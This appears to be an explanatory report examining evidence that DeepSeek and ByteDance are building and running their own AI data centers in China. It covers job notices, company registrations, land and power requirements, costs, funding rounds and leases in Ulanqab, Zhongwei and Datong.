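# DeepSeek and ByteDance move into building and running data centers

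## What Yicai reported in August 2026, and how a data center is built and paid for

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, both develop large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Both companies need data centers, which are buildings that house, power, cool and connect servers. Chinese sources often call a data center an IDC, for internet data center. They call an AI data center a *zhisuan zhongxin*, or "intelligent computing center". An AI data center has dense racks of AI chips, a high-capacity power supply and usually liquid cooling.

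In August 2026 the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that DeepSeek was hiring a data center team in Hangzhou, Beijing and Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. It also reported that ByteDance had set up new subsidiaries in Ulanqab and Zhongwei, a city in the Ningxia region. Yicai took both moves as signs that Chinese technology companies now compete for land, power and networks as well as chips.

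### What the Yicai story rests on

Yicai published reporter Ma Yifan's original story in Chinese on August 11 as *DeepSeek招土木工程师，科技大厂争锋延伸至传统资源领域* by 马 (2026), where 马 is the surname Ma. A much shorter English version, Ma's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*, followed on August 12.

DeepSeek's job notice is the best-supported part of the story. DeepSeek posted it on its own website, Ma quoted it at length in Chinese, and TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026) reported the same contents, citing DeepSeek's recruitment site. The company wants people trained in fields including electrical, energy, environmental and civil engineering, for projects ranging from megawatt-scale rooms to gigawatt-scale campuses. So DeepSeek is certainly looking for people who can build data centers. But a job notice commits a company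 to very little, and neither outlet reported a plot of land, a permit, a budget or an opening date.

Ma gave details about ByteDance of the kind found in China's company register, but did not name the register. On July 21 a ByteDance company in Beijing set up two subsidiaries in Zhongwei, with registered capital of 220 million and 240 million yuan and a business scope that includes leasing non-residential property. Registered capital is the amount shareholders commit to pay in, not the cost of a project, and a business scope lists activities a company may undertake but doesn't have to. Ma made the link to data centers, writing that ByteDance's new companies in Zhongwei and Ulanqab are closely tied to the growth of computing infrastructure there, but cited no document or person for this. The English version includes this link but omits the date, the capital and the leasing scope.

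According to an unnamed industry source, data centers for training (the computation that produces a model) can be built in remote places with cheaper land and electricity, while those for inference (running the finished model to answer users) have to be closer to developed regions.

The source of the headline claim about land, power and networks is less clear. The Chinese article presents it in its own paragraph, without a source, as a conclusion from what came before. In the English version, Ma attributes it to the unnamed person. The Chinese version came first and is fuller, so the claim is probably the reporter's inference and was attributed to the source by mistake during translation or editing. The English version is more cautious elsewhere, where it says only that the companies "appear to have begun" to develop their own infrastructure. It also leaves out an investor's warning about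 returns on data centers.

*'데이터센터 확장' 노리는 中 빅테크, 기대·우려 시선 공존* (박, 2026), a Korean report, again gives different details. It places the July 21 subsidiaries in both Ulanqab and Zhongwei, and says the remote sites are for inference, not training.

Yicai also treats the two companies as part of one trend, in which "asset-light" firms take on buildings and land. This fits DeepSeek better than ByteDance, because building data centers would be a new business for DeepSeek. Wu, Denain and Ho of Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, read the job postings of six Chinese AI companies in June 2026. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), they noted that ByteDance and Alibaba have operated their own data centers for some time, while startups have rented computing from cloud providers and are only now starting to build. They also found a DeepSeek posting for a data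 center job in Inner Mongolia, weeks before Yicai's story.

How far DeepSeek and ByteDance have moved into building and running data centers depends on what a data center consists of and who pays for each part. So does whether the move is wise, since either company could spend the same money on chips and rent the buildings instead.

### The parts, and who can own them

Nobody can own land in mainland China. A company either obtains the right to use land for up to 50 years and owns the building on it, or leases a building from someone else, generally for 15 to 20 years. These terms come from the 2024 annual report (*Form 20-F*) of GDS Holdings, a Chinese landlord that runs 91 data centers of its own. If a company with a land right starts construction more than a year late, the government may charge it an idle land fee of up to 20% of the price of the right, and after two years may take the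 land back without compensation. A land grant is therefore much better evidence that a company intends to build than a new subsidiary is.

High-voltage lines bring power to a substation next to the site, and diesel generators provide backup if the grid fails. In China, the operator also needs an energy quota, which the authorities grant after an energy conservation review. Inside the building, electrical equipment carries power to the racks, often along two complete and separate paths, so that one can fail without stopping the servers. GDS builds about 90% of its capacity this way.

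AI data centers differ from ordinary ones most in how they are cooled. A rack is a cabinet of servers a little over two meters tall. In a data center without AI, a rack commonly draws about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, while a standard Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips draws more than 100. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators pump a liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it to large cooling units outside the building. Researchers find unannounced data centers by spotting these units in satellite images.

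The network connection comes from telecommunications carriers, usually several of them. Last come the servers themselves, with the AI chips inside.

Each of these layers can have a different owner. GDS, for instance, has build-operate-transfer projects, in which it builds and runs a data center for one customer and hands it over when the contract ends. In some of these projects, the customer owns the bare building and leases it to GDS, usually for ten years. A similar arrangement is one possible reason the business scope of ByteDance's new subsidiaries includes leasing.

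### The order of building

GDS Holdings starts looking for sites a few years before it needs them. It secures the land or building, the permits, the energy quota and the carriers' connections, and draws up the design. Construction starts six months to more than two years before delivery, depending on how complex the project is. Once the building's shell is up, contractors install the electrical and cooling equipment, engineers test all of it together, and the authorities give approval to operate. The servers go in after that, and a large customer typically takes another 6 to 24 months to fill the space. GDS saves money by equipping rooms one at a time, as customers sign for them.

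AI companies in a hurry have built faster. Epoch AI puts construction of OpenAI's very large site in Abilene, Texas, at around two years, but also cites reports that Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first big data center in 122 days, after being told it would take two years. Still, at GDS's pace, a company that only started looking for land in the summer of 2026 would be unlikely to have a working building before 2028. DeepSeek's notice does not show whether the company is starting that late, because the jobs cover the whole process of planning, construction, testing and operations.

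### Megawatts, IT power and PUE

AI companies usually give a data center's size in units of power. One megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts, enough to power somewhat fewer than ten of the Nvidia racks described above. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly what Seattle uses on average. DeepSeek's phrase about rooms and campuses therefore covers sizes that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

A data center's stated power can also refer to either its IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment alone, or the power for the whole site, which is higher because of cooling and electrical losses. Where it lacks better information, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that sites run by companies like Google and Amazon need 1.2 times their IT power, and that other sites need 1.4 times. A "1 GW campus" could therefore mean 1 GW of computing, or a 1 GW grid connection that leaves about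 710 MW for computing at the 1.4 ratio. Epoch AI estimates that actual use is typically 60–80% of capacity, because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance.

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, measures the overhead in energy over time. It is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. If a hall with 10 MW of IT power runs at full load for a day, its computers use 240 megawatt-hours. At a PUE of 1.24, the 2024 average for GDS's newer data centers, the whole site uses 298 megawatt-hours. At 1.52, the industry average in Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), it uses 365, and none of the extra 67 goes to computing. The industry average includes many small and old sites. Weighted by size, it falls to 1.36, and new large sites routinely report 1.3 or less.

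### Training and inference

The same kind of building can be used for training and inference, but the two have different requirements. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, recent training runs for the most advanced models take around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which companies spread over hundreds of thousands of chips to finish in a reasonable time. One chatbot reply takes about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations, so a single training run takes about as many as a trillion replies. Companies also use many times as much computing for experiments and abandoned models as for the final run.

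Network delay hardly affects users while a model trains, but it matters during inference because users are often waiting for a response. The inference load also depends on the number of users and the length of the answers they request. This reasoning is behind the division of sites that Yicai's unnamed source described.

### Three ways to get computing capacity

An AI company can build its own data center, rent space in someone else's, or rent computing power. In self-build, the company that uses the data center also commissions and owns the building. In wholesale leasing, a specialist landlord builds and runs the data center and rents whole halls or buildings to one tenant, which usually installs its own servers. In cloud computing, the customer pays to use someone else's chips and never deals with the building.

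Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data center at about $38 billion per GW of IT power. Of that, $26 billion is for servers and network equipment, and $12 billion is for the facility, land and utility works. At that rate, a company that needs 10 MW of IT power would spend about $260 million on servers and network equipment and $120 million on the rest.

| | Self-build | Wholesale leasing | Cloud computing |
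|---|---|---|---|
| Land, building, power and cooling equipment ($120 million) | The AI company | The landlord | The cloud provider or its landlord |
| Servers and network equipment ($260 million) | The AI company | The AI company | Usually the cloud provider |
| What the AI company pays afterwards | Electricity, staff and upkeep | Rent for space and power capacity, plus the electricity it uses | A fee for computing, with everything else inside the price |

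GDS's contracts with cloud and large internet companies run for three to ten years, generally at a fixed price for the capacity, and the customer owes a minimum amount even while it is still moving in. A tenant that turns out to need only 5 MW can therefore have to keep paying rent on capacity it doesn't use for some years. A company that built its own data center pays no rent, but it has already spent $120 million on a building that is half empty.

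The servers cost about twice as much as everything around them, so the choice between owning and renting the data center affects roughly a third of the total cost, at least for a company that buys its own chips. Epoch applies the same rate to every site regardless of chips or location, and most of the sites it tracks are American, so the split may well be different for Chinese projects.

Ulanqab may already have an example of such a split. The landlord VNET lets customers place their own servers in its data centers, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus there with 221 MW of IT power and chips that ByteDance possibly owns and uses. Epoch puts the capital cost at $8.4 billion. At its standard rates, about $5.7 billion of that is for servers and network equipment and $2.7 billion is for the site. If ByteDance does own the equipment, it has spent about twice as much on the campus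 as VNET has.

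## What is known of DeepSeek's data center plans

DeepSeek does not appear to have announced a data center. The evidence for its plans comes from its own job notices, press reports that cite unnamed people, and journalists' inferences. The job notices are the best evidence because they come from the company. They show that DeepSeek is hiring people to plan, build and run data centers, some of them in Ulanqab. The reported size and opening date of the Ulanqab site come from unnamed people.

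### Job notices from April to June 2026

In April 2026, DeepSeek advertised for a senior data center delivery manager and a senior data center operations engineer, both in Ulanqab. It had never offered jobs there before, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *DeepSeek擬在內蒙古建大型AI數據中心* (2026). CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* reported that the jobs paid up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month and covered a project from its start through construction to handover and operation. It also said DeepSeek was planning to build a data center, but the only evidence it gave was the job openings.

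In June, DeepSeek added an opening for a design and planning engineer. *DeepSeek开招土木老哥* (2026), by the Chinese AI news outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reproduces much of the notice. DeepSeek offered applicants the chance to work on infrastructure "from MW to GW". The job required no experience, but there was a separate track for people with more than seven years. By mid-June all three jobs were open at once, according to Amanda Liang's *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute* (2026).

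The design engineer's duties below come from the notice. For the other two jobs, the table gives what such work usually involves.

| Job | Advertised | Main work | Stage of a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and planning engineer | June | Plans the campus and its halls; reviews designs for power, cooling, racks and network; sets standards for choosing equipment | Mostly before construction |
| Senior delivery manager | April | Coordinates builders and suppliers, tracks progress, and arranges testing and handover | From the start of the project to handover |
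| Senior operations engineer | April | Keeps power and cooling running and deals with faults | From shortly before handover onwards |

A single building project starts with design and ends with operation, but DeepSeek advertised the jobs in nearly the opposite order. It may be hiring for every stage of one project at once. Or it may need some staff to run rented space soon and others to work on a building of its own that it has only begun to plan.

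The April jobs fit either renting or building, since a company that leases a hall still needs people to check that it is ready and to look after the equipment once it is running. The June job is better evidence for building, because its duties include planning whole campuses and working with architects and construction teams. But a very large tenant might also want its own engineer to influence the design of a building that a landlord puts up for it.

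量子位 inferred from the June notice that DeepSeek's project had reached early planning. The duties in the notice fit that reading, since a company writes design standards and decides how to choose equipment before it orders anything. But a company can also do this work before it has a site or has decided to build.

DeepSeek may already have been using a data center in Inner Mongolia. US officials believe it used Nvidia's Blackwell chips there, although Nvidia does not officially sell them in China, according to *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (Avdeev, 2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If the officials are right, the April operations job could have been at that data center, and would not be evidence of a new one.

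On June 25, DeepSeek published 33 job openings and said it was trying to at least double the size of every department, which includes product managers and office staff as well as engineers. Liu (2026) reported for Yicai, in *DeepSeek计划所有部门扩招一倍，还开放了一个特别岗位*, that the openings also included a data center team, with jobs in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab.

Yicai's August story almost certainly described a June notice that had been online for nearly seven weeks. Liu quoted a line from the June notice in which DeepSeek said it was building not only data centers but the infrastructure that future AI agents will depend on. In August, 박 quoted the same line from the notice that Yicai had just reported, and the three cities were also the same. The hiring came before Bloomberg's report of a 1 GW site, but because Yicai's story came after that report, a reader could easily take the hiring as a further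 step that confirmed it.

### The reported 1 GW site in Ulanqab

Bloomberg reported at the end of July that DeepSeek planned to add 1 GW of computing capacity in Ulanqab, about 350 km northwest of Beijing, by building its own facility and renting capacity from other companies. Two people told Bloomberg that DeepSeek wanted at least part of the capacity running by late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. The fullest summary of the report is *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

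Bloomberg's report relies on very few sources, all unnamed. According to 香港中通社, the 1 GW figure came from a single person. Many outlets have since repeated it, but their stories are based on Bloomberg's and add no independent support.

It is also unclear what the 1 GW includes. In 凤凰网's summary, it could be the total for the building and the rented capacity together, while Avdeev describes a 1 GW campus, apparently with the rented capacity in addition. If 1 GW is the total, DeepSeek's own facility could be a few hundred megawatts or less. The summaries also don't specify whether 1 GW means IT power or power for the whole site.

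The plan is big on any of these readings. A 1 GW data center would be far larger than any that a Chinese company now operates, 凤凰网 noted, though American companies have projects of 3 and 5 GW. It would also greatly increase DeepSeek's computing capacity. In July a document leaked that purported to record a four-hour meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang put the company's computing power at the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If each chip and its share of the server need about 1.4 kilowatts, as in the Nvidia racks described earlier, that comes to roughly 28 MW. A site with 1 GW of IT power would have about 35 times as much.

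Late 2027 was about 17 months away when Bloomberg published, which is tight for a new building. At GDS's pace, construction alone could take longer. DeepSeek could meet the date if it already had land, permits and an energy quota by the summer of 2026, or if it built unusually fast. Starting with rented halls would be easier, since the unnamed people spoke only of "at least part" of the capacity. That would also explain why DeepSeek wanted a delivery manager and an operations engineer before it advertised for a designer.

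Later reports describe the building with more certainty than the evidence supports. On September 4, The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* described a site that DeepSeek had not confirmed. Three days later, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) referred to a data center that DeepSeek "is building", again citing unnamed people. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times used similar words in October. None of the three reported a construction start, a contractor or an address, so the shift from "plans" to "is building" may only be a change of wording. A chip order would not show that DeepSeek is building a data center either, because it could install the chips in a rented hall.

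### What the job notices cannot show

A job notice does not show that a company has land, permits, a power contract or a building under construction. DeepSeek could fill every post and still decide to rent all its data centers, since the new staff would be useful for choosing and supervising landlords.

No report published up to early December 2026 appears to identify any of these four things for DeepSeek. The most recent hiring news is from October 27, when TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) described rapid expansion. Its only mention of data centers was the construction jobs in Ulanqab from the June announcement.

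Other companies' projects in the same city are better documented. *梁文锋的500亿，投向一座北方小城* (2026), a long article on Ulanqab by the Chinese venture capital outlet 投中网, reports that GDS signed an agreement there in June to invest more than 30 billion yuan over five years, and that VNET has a 10.6 billion yuan project. For DeepSeek, the article relies on Bloomberg's report, the job notices and an unattributed report about chips. Bloomberg consulted a third party's list of projects approved by the local government. The list included more than ten companies planning to build in Ulanqab, but 凤凰网's summary does not name DeepSeek as one of them.

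This is only weak evidence that DeepSeek has no site. A subsidiary with an unfamiliar name or a landlord could hold the land on DeepSeek's behalf. If the project is at the planning stage, there may not be much to find yet.

### High-Flyer's clusters and the "asset-light" label

DeepSeek's parent, the investment fund High-Flyer, had already invested in large computing clusters, which Yicai leaves out when it describes an "asset-light" company taking on heavy assets for the first time. In 2019 High-Flyer spent nearly 200 million yuan on a cluster called Firefly One. In 2021 it spent another 1 billion yuan on Firefly Two, which had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. According to 投中网, no more than five companies in China had that many AI chips at the time. The cluster's average occupancy in 2022 was above 96%.

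投中网 writes that High-Flyer built these clusters itself, but it could have done so in rented space, and no published account seems to settle whether it owned the buildings. Firefly Two cost 1 billion yuan for 10,000 chips, or 100,000 yuan per chip. That also had to cover servers and networking, which would leave little for a building, so High-Flyer seems to have spent mostly on machines. 量子位 also traces DeepSeek's computing back to the Hanggang cloud data center, named after a Hangzhou steel company, and likens the new plans to building a ship after years of borrowing one.

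Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek rented its computing or ran its own data centers in the years after Firefly Two. 投中网 says that DeepSeek relied on rented computing for V3 and R1, but gives no source. Xu (2026), in *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, lists the ability to run its own data center as one of DeepSeek's three unusual advantages. Xu had assumed that the company's data centers were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing. Both accounts could be right if DeepSeek ran its own machines in someone else's building and rented more computing when it needed it.

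So "asset-light" is probably accurate for land and buildings, but not for machines, which make up most of the cost. It became even less accurate in 2026, when DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure between January and July, compared with about 1.2 billion in all of 2025, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. The total covers both rented servers and purchased chips, and 张 does not give the split. DeepSeek's revenue over the same seven months was about 475 million yuan, according to two people with knowledge of its finances cited in The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. It therefore spent about 23 times its revenue on computing, and there was not yet any sign of a building.

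### Where the money comes from

Spending on that scale depends on investors, and DeepSeek had none from outside until June 2026. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported that its first round raised more than $7 billion, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the main outside backers. Liu gave the total as 51 billion yuan, citing a company data service. Liu also published an unconfirmed list of investors, in which Liang Wenfeng contributed about 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and CATL 5 billion. The press usually describes the round as 50 billion yuan of outside money, but if the list is right, outsiders provided only about 31 billion.

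The terms gave those outsiders little say in how DeepSeek spends the money, including on data centers. According to *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (TechHorizon, 2026), all except the state's AI fund had to invest through an entity that Liang Wenfeng holds, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years.

By mid-July, DeepSeek was in talks about a second funding round at a valuation of $70 billion (Jiang, 2026, *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round*). It suspended the round later that month after Liang Wenfeng's remarks to investors spread online (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). By late August it was negotiating again, seeking 50 billion yuan. The target then doubled, and on October 30 TechHorizon, citing foreign press reports, put the final sum at 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors.

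The second round has almost certainly closed, although DeepSeek has not announced it. On November 20, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that China's company register now lists the investors in a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. The filing does not give the amount invested. The stake is consistent with press reports of 105.5 billion yuan invested at a valuation of 615.5 billion, which would be 17.1%, but it would be equally consistent if both figures were too high or too low by the same proportion.

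China Mobile, one of the larger new investors, contributed about 7.7% of the round. 凤凰网 lists it among the companies that favor Ulanqab for data centers. It could therefore supply the capacity DeepSeek wants to rent, though nobody has reported such a deal.

Published accounts contain little of what DeepSeek told these investors about infrastructure. In the leaked July document, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the computing power. 凤凰网's summary of the document covers computing power and the supply of Chinese chips, but not land or buildings. In October, Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper report that the second round would pay for model training, computing infrastructure and hiring. It gave no breakdown, and DeepSeek did not comment.

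According to TechHorizon, DeepSeek doubled the round because the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million to about 19 million yuan, and because it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended. These reasons also had nothing to do with buildings. 投中网's headline says that Liang Wenfeng's 50 billion yuan is going to Ulanqab, but the article presents this only as what outside observers generally believe. The two rounds total about 156 billion yuan, slightly less than the 160 to 170 billion that Chinese brokers estimate for a single 1 GW site, according to 投中网. DeepSeek also has to pay for training, staff and the servers it already rents.

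## What ByteDance is building and what it still rents

ByteDance uses far more computing power than DeepSeek. The best available estimate is that it occupies nearly 5 GW of data center capacity in China and rents almost all of it. It also builds some data centers of its own, and there is better evidence for this than the two company registrations in Yicai's story.

### The two companies in Zhongwei

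Ma's figures in Yicai for the companies' registered capital, 220 million and 240 million yuan, are almost certainly ten times too small. On July 23 the financial newspaper Securities Times, in *抖音在宁夏中卫成立两家新公司* (2026), gave 2.2 billion and 2.4 billion, citing Qichacha, an app that displays China's company register. ITBear's *字节跳动全资控股新公司中卫成立 注册资本22亿聚焦科技领域* (2026) and *字节跳动全资控股新公司中卫朔方星河科技成立，注册资本达24亿* (2026) give the same figures for the first and second companies respectively. Chinese writers count large sums in units of 100 million, and Ma probably wrote 2.2 units instead of 22 for the first company.

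The headline of *字节跳动投资46亿在宁夏成立两家新公司 低电价+绿电直供 让中卫成算力香饽饽* (2026), from Ningxia's public broadcaster 宁夏广播电视台, puts ByteDance's investment at 4.6 billion yuan, which is the sum of the larger figures for the two companies' registered capital. "Investment" is too strong a word, because ByteDance may not have paid in any of that capital yet.

Both companies are in Zhongwei and have the city's name in their names. The Korean report by 박 also placed the July 21 registrations in Ulanqab, probably by combining the date in Ma's Chinese article with a sentence in Ma's English version about new subsidiaries in both cities. According to 青橙财经's *“Token之都”为什么是乌兰察布* (2026), ByteDance set up four subsidiaries in Inner Mongolia in the first half of 2026, with combined registered capital of 4.5 billion yuan. The Ulanqab companies Ma meant are separate from the Zhongwei ones and are probably among these four.

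A business scope that includes leasing non-residential property lets a company own a building and rent it to an outsider or a sister company. One ByteDance subsidiary might own a data center while another owns the servers inside and pays it rent. Large groups often divide assets this way to keep property debts and taxes separate from the rest of the business. At the end of July, ByteDance also set up an equipment leasing company, as Securities Times reported in *字节跳动投资成立设备租赁公司* (2026). That company could own and lease out servers in the same way, though nobody has reported any connection with Zhongwei.

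It is hard to tell from the scope what kind of building ByteDance has in mind. In June it set up a company in Beijing whose scope also includes leasing non-residential property, according to Eastmoney's *字节跳动在北京成立云瑞长石科技公司* (2026). That company later bought land for offices. A new Shanghai subsidiary may also lease and manage property, and 钟 (2026), in *抖音成立汇智观云科技公司*, thought it might hold offices, computing infrastructure or both. Eastmoney's *抖音在乌鲁木齐投资成立科技新公司* lists a company that ByteDance registered in November in Urumqi, in China's far west. Its scope is nearly the same as that of the two companies in Zhongwei.

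The new companies' location and size are better clues. ByteDance has little obvious need for billions of yuan of offices in Zhongwei, and according to the Ningxia broadcaster's headline, cheap power and a direct supply of renewable electricity make the city attractive for computing. So Ma was probably right to link the companies to data centers. But the reports on the companies mention no plot of land, permit or construction date, and ByteDance could still use them to own equipment in rented halls.

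ByteDance's land purchases in Beijing are much better documented, but they are not for data centers. According to *年内第三次出手！字节系今年已斥资近90亿元在北京拿地* (陈, 2026), ByteDance companies bought three plots there between February and September for nearly 9 billion yuan. One, bought in April for 3.3 billion yuan, is for AI research, and its contract requires construction to start by March 31, 2027 and finish three years later. Another is for a digital economy park, and the third is for offices that could hold about 4,000 desks.

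### What ByteDance builds for itself

The clearest evidence that ByteDance is building its own data centers is a notice it published on June 17, 2026, seeking firms to test its "self-built" data centers in mainland China. 华尔街见闻 reported the notice in *字节跳动发布自建数据中心机房综合测试服务供应商意向征询* (2026). The firms would review each project's documents, check the equipment, measure the rooms' performance and energy efficiency, and run all the systems together. Each building would have between 22 and 60 MW of IT power.

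This kind of testing comes near the end of construction, so ByteDance probably expects to finish some buildings fairly soon. However, it was asking firms to join a pool of suppliers, not to bid for a particular job. Yicai's own brief on the notice gives the same range of sizes, and neither outlet reported how many buildings are planned or where. The number matters because ByteDance would need between 17 and 46 buildings in this size range to reach 1 GW.

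One self-build project has a known location, the city of Datong in northern Shanxi province. Chen, in *ByteDance to invest US$614 million in computing centre in China*, reported that ByteDance would spend 4.5 billion yuan on a computing center there. Data Center Dynamics' *ByteDance to develop $614m AI data center in Shanxi province, China* reported that the provincial government had approved the project and that the developer was a company ByteDance controls. The plan included six two-story data center buildings and one building for other uses, totaling about 205,000 square meters. The project was the second phase of a larger campus.

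The Korea Times (2025) reported that the Datong buildings will hold 15,604 server cabinets, while Data Center Dynamics reported 12,604, so one of them probably has a digit wrong. Each cabinet can draw 12 kW, for a total of 187 MW by the first count or 151 MW by the second. That works out to about 31 or 25 MW per building, and both are within the range in the June notice.

A 12-kilowatt cabinet can power roughly one server with eight Nvidia H-series chips, but the 72-chip racks described earlier need far more. Unless it has changed since the approval, ByteDance's design therefore looks more like an ordinary data center than one for the densest AI equipment.

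The budget is also low, at $3–4 million per MW. That is about a third of Epoch AI's standard rate for the site alone, without servers. Building in China may be that much cheaper, or the 4.5 billion yuan may exclude some of the equipment. It almost certainly excludes AI servers. The registered capital of the two Zhongwei companies is about the same as the whole Datong budget, so ByteDance could add a similar amount of capacity in Zhongwei if it spent all of that capital on buildings.

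Some of the Datong campus may already be running. Baxtel, a commercial directory of data centers, lists the campus as operational and built in 2025, and a second Baxtel entry lists another building there as under construction for 2027. This is weaker evidence than the provincial approval, because neither entry identifies the phase or explains how Baxtel checked the information. The campus could also be confused with a rented site, since ByteDance is a customer of the landlord ChinData at a similarly named campus near Datong.

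ByteDance may have built more than this. Wu and colleagues found that it already operates data centers, and it may have built some of those too, although a company can also operate a hall that it rents. 青橙财经 mentions 82 billion yuan of earlier ByteDance investment, apparently in Inner Mongolia, but gives no source or breakdown. Most of that money could have gone to servers in other companies' buildings.

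### What ByteDance rents in China

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. They base the estimate on more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 operators. They put the national total at over 24 GW, so ByteDance's share would be about 4.8 GW. That share covers everything ByteDance runs, including video apps and AI.

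SemiAnalysis tries to identify the tenant of each building, and for leading operators it also divides capacity based on what it knows of their customer mix. The result could easily be off by a few percentage points, because ByteDance and many of its landlords are private companies. Each point is about 240 MW, more than the entire second phase at Datong.

Still, the claim that ByteDance rents nearly everything fits what is known about its own buildings. The second phase at Datong would be 3–4% of 4.8 GW. That share could be nearer 5% if the 24 GW total is power for whole sites and not IT power. To own a tenth of the 4.8 GW, ByteDance would need about 480 MW, equal to eight of the largest buildings in the June notice or 22 of the smallest.

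ByteDance's competitors own more of the data centers they use. According to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combine their own data centers with rented ones, while Huawei relies mainly on its own.

ByteDance's biggest reported lease is with VNET. *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* (Cao and Cai, March 2026) reported an order for about 500 MW, citing unnamed people who gave no price or location. That would be very large for VNET, which had 783 MW of wholesale capacity in service the previous September. By the end of June 2026, VNET had 1,007 MW in service and another 585 MW under construction, according to Pulse 2.0's *VNET*.

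Much of the order is probably for buildings that VNET had not finished by then. Its customers together had committed to 970 MW of its capacity, only 296 MW more than a year earlier. That increase is too small to include a 500 MW order unless other tenants gave up a lot of space. So a signed lease, like a land purchase, doesn't mean ByteDance is already using the capacity.

VNET and GDS are the two Chinese landlords listed in the United States, so their orders are relatively easy to follow. But Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the two won barely a third of the orders ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and 2026. Most of ByteDance's landlords are therefore probably companies that disclose much less.

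In September the South China Morning Post reported on a much bigger expansion, of 5 to 6 GW in Ulanqab. Accounts of this report differ on who would build the expansion. 鞭牛士Bianews, in *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), and ServerNews both describe talks with local data center providers, while 青橙财经 says ByteDance plans to build a new campus in the city's Jining district. The first version is more likely, because ByteDance usually rents, and renting would require talks with providers. But 鞭牛士Bianews and ServerNews drew on the same trade publication, so their agreement adds little support, and a provider could also build a campus that ByteDance then buys.

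The 5 to 6 GW under discussion is more than ByteDance is estimated to use in all of China today. Ulanqab had about 1.2 GW running and 12.5 GW of commitments, according to Goldman Sachs figures in 虎嗅网's *我的五线老家成了“Token之都”* (2026). Many of the committed projects were still going through preliminary paperwork, and the earliest would open at the end of 2027. The talks are therefore much better evidence of how much capacity ByteDance wants than of how much it will get. If ByteDance did rent the full 5 to 6 GW, the share of its data centers that it owns would probably fall, even if it finished every building it is known to be planning.

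### VNET's Bayin campus

ByteDance may already rent space at VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab. Epoch AI estimated 221 MW there, mainly from satellite images, which show workers clearing the land in March 2024 and five buildings under construction by February 2025. Epoch identifies the cooling units outside each building and estimates how much heat they can remove. Since nearly all the electricity servers use turns into heat, this gives a rough limit on the power of the servers inside.

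Epoch then assumes that a building starts operating three months after its structure is complete. By that estimate, the first building opened in July 2025 with 38 MW, and three more brought the total to 221 MW by December. Epoch also assumes that the buildings use Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and so estimates their computing power as equal to about 123,000 Nvidia H100s.

Each step is less certain than the one before. The buildings and cooling units are visible, so VNET has almost certainly built a large campus. The power estimate depends on Epoch's model of the cooling equipment and measures what the site can support. Actual use may be well below that if the tenant is still moving in. The chip count could be wrong even if the power estimate is right, because different chips do different amounts of computing per watt.

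A satellite image can't show who the tenant is, and Epoch marks its identification of ByteDance as "speculative". VNET has said only that the campus is for large language models and handles training. ByteDance is a reasonable guess, given its reported order from VNET and its need for AI computing, but other companies would fit too.

Epoch expects the campus to reach 700 MW around the end of 2027, an increase of 479 MW. The increase is close to the 500 MW in ByteDance's reported order, and the two may be the same capacity. The match could also be a coincidence, since VNET cleared much of the land more than a year before the order. Adding the two would risk counting the same halls twice, and both may overlap with the 4.8 GW that SemiAnalysis estimates for ByteDance as a whole.

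| | Capacity | Who owns the buildings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ByteDance capacity in China | About 4.8 GW | Landlords, nearly all of it | Estimated to be in place |
| Datong, second phase | 151 or 187 MW | ByteDance | Approved; the campus is reportedly in operation |
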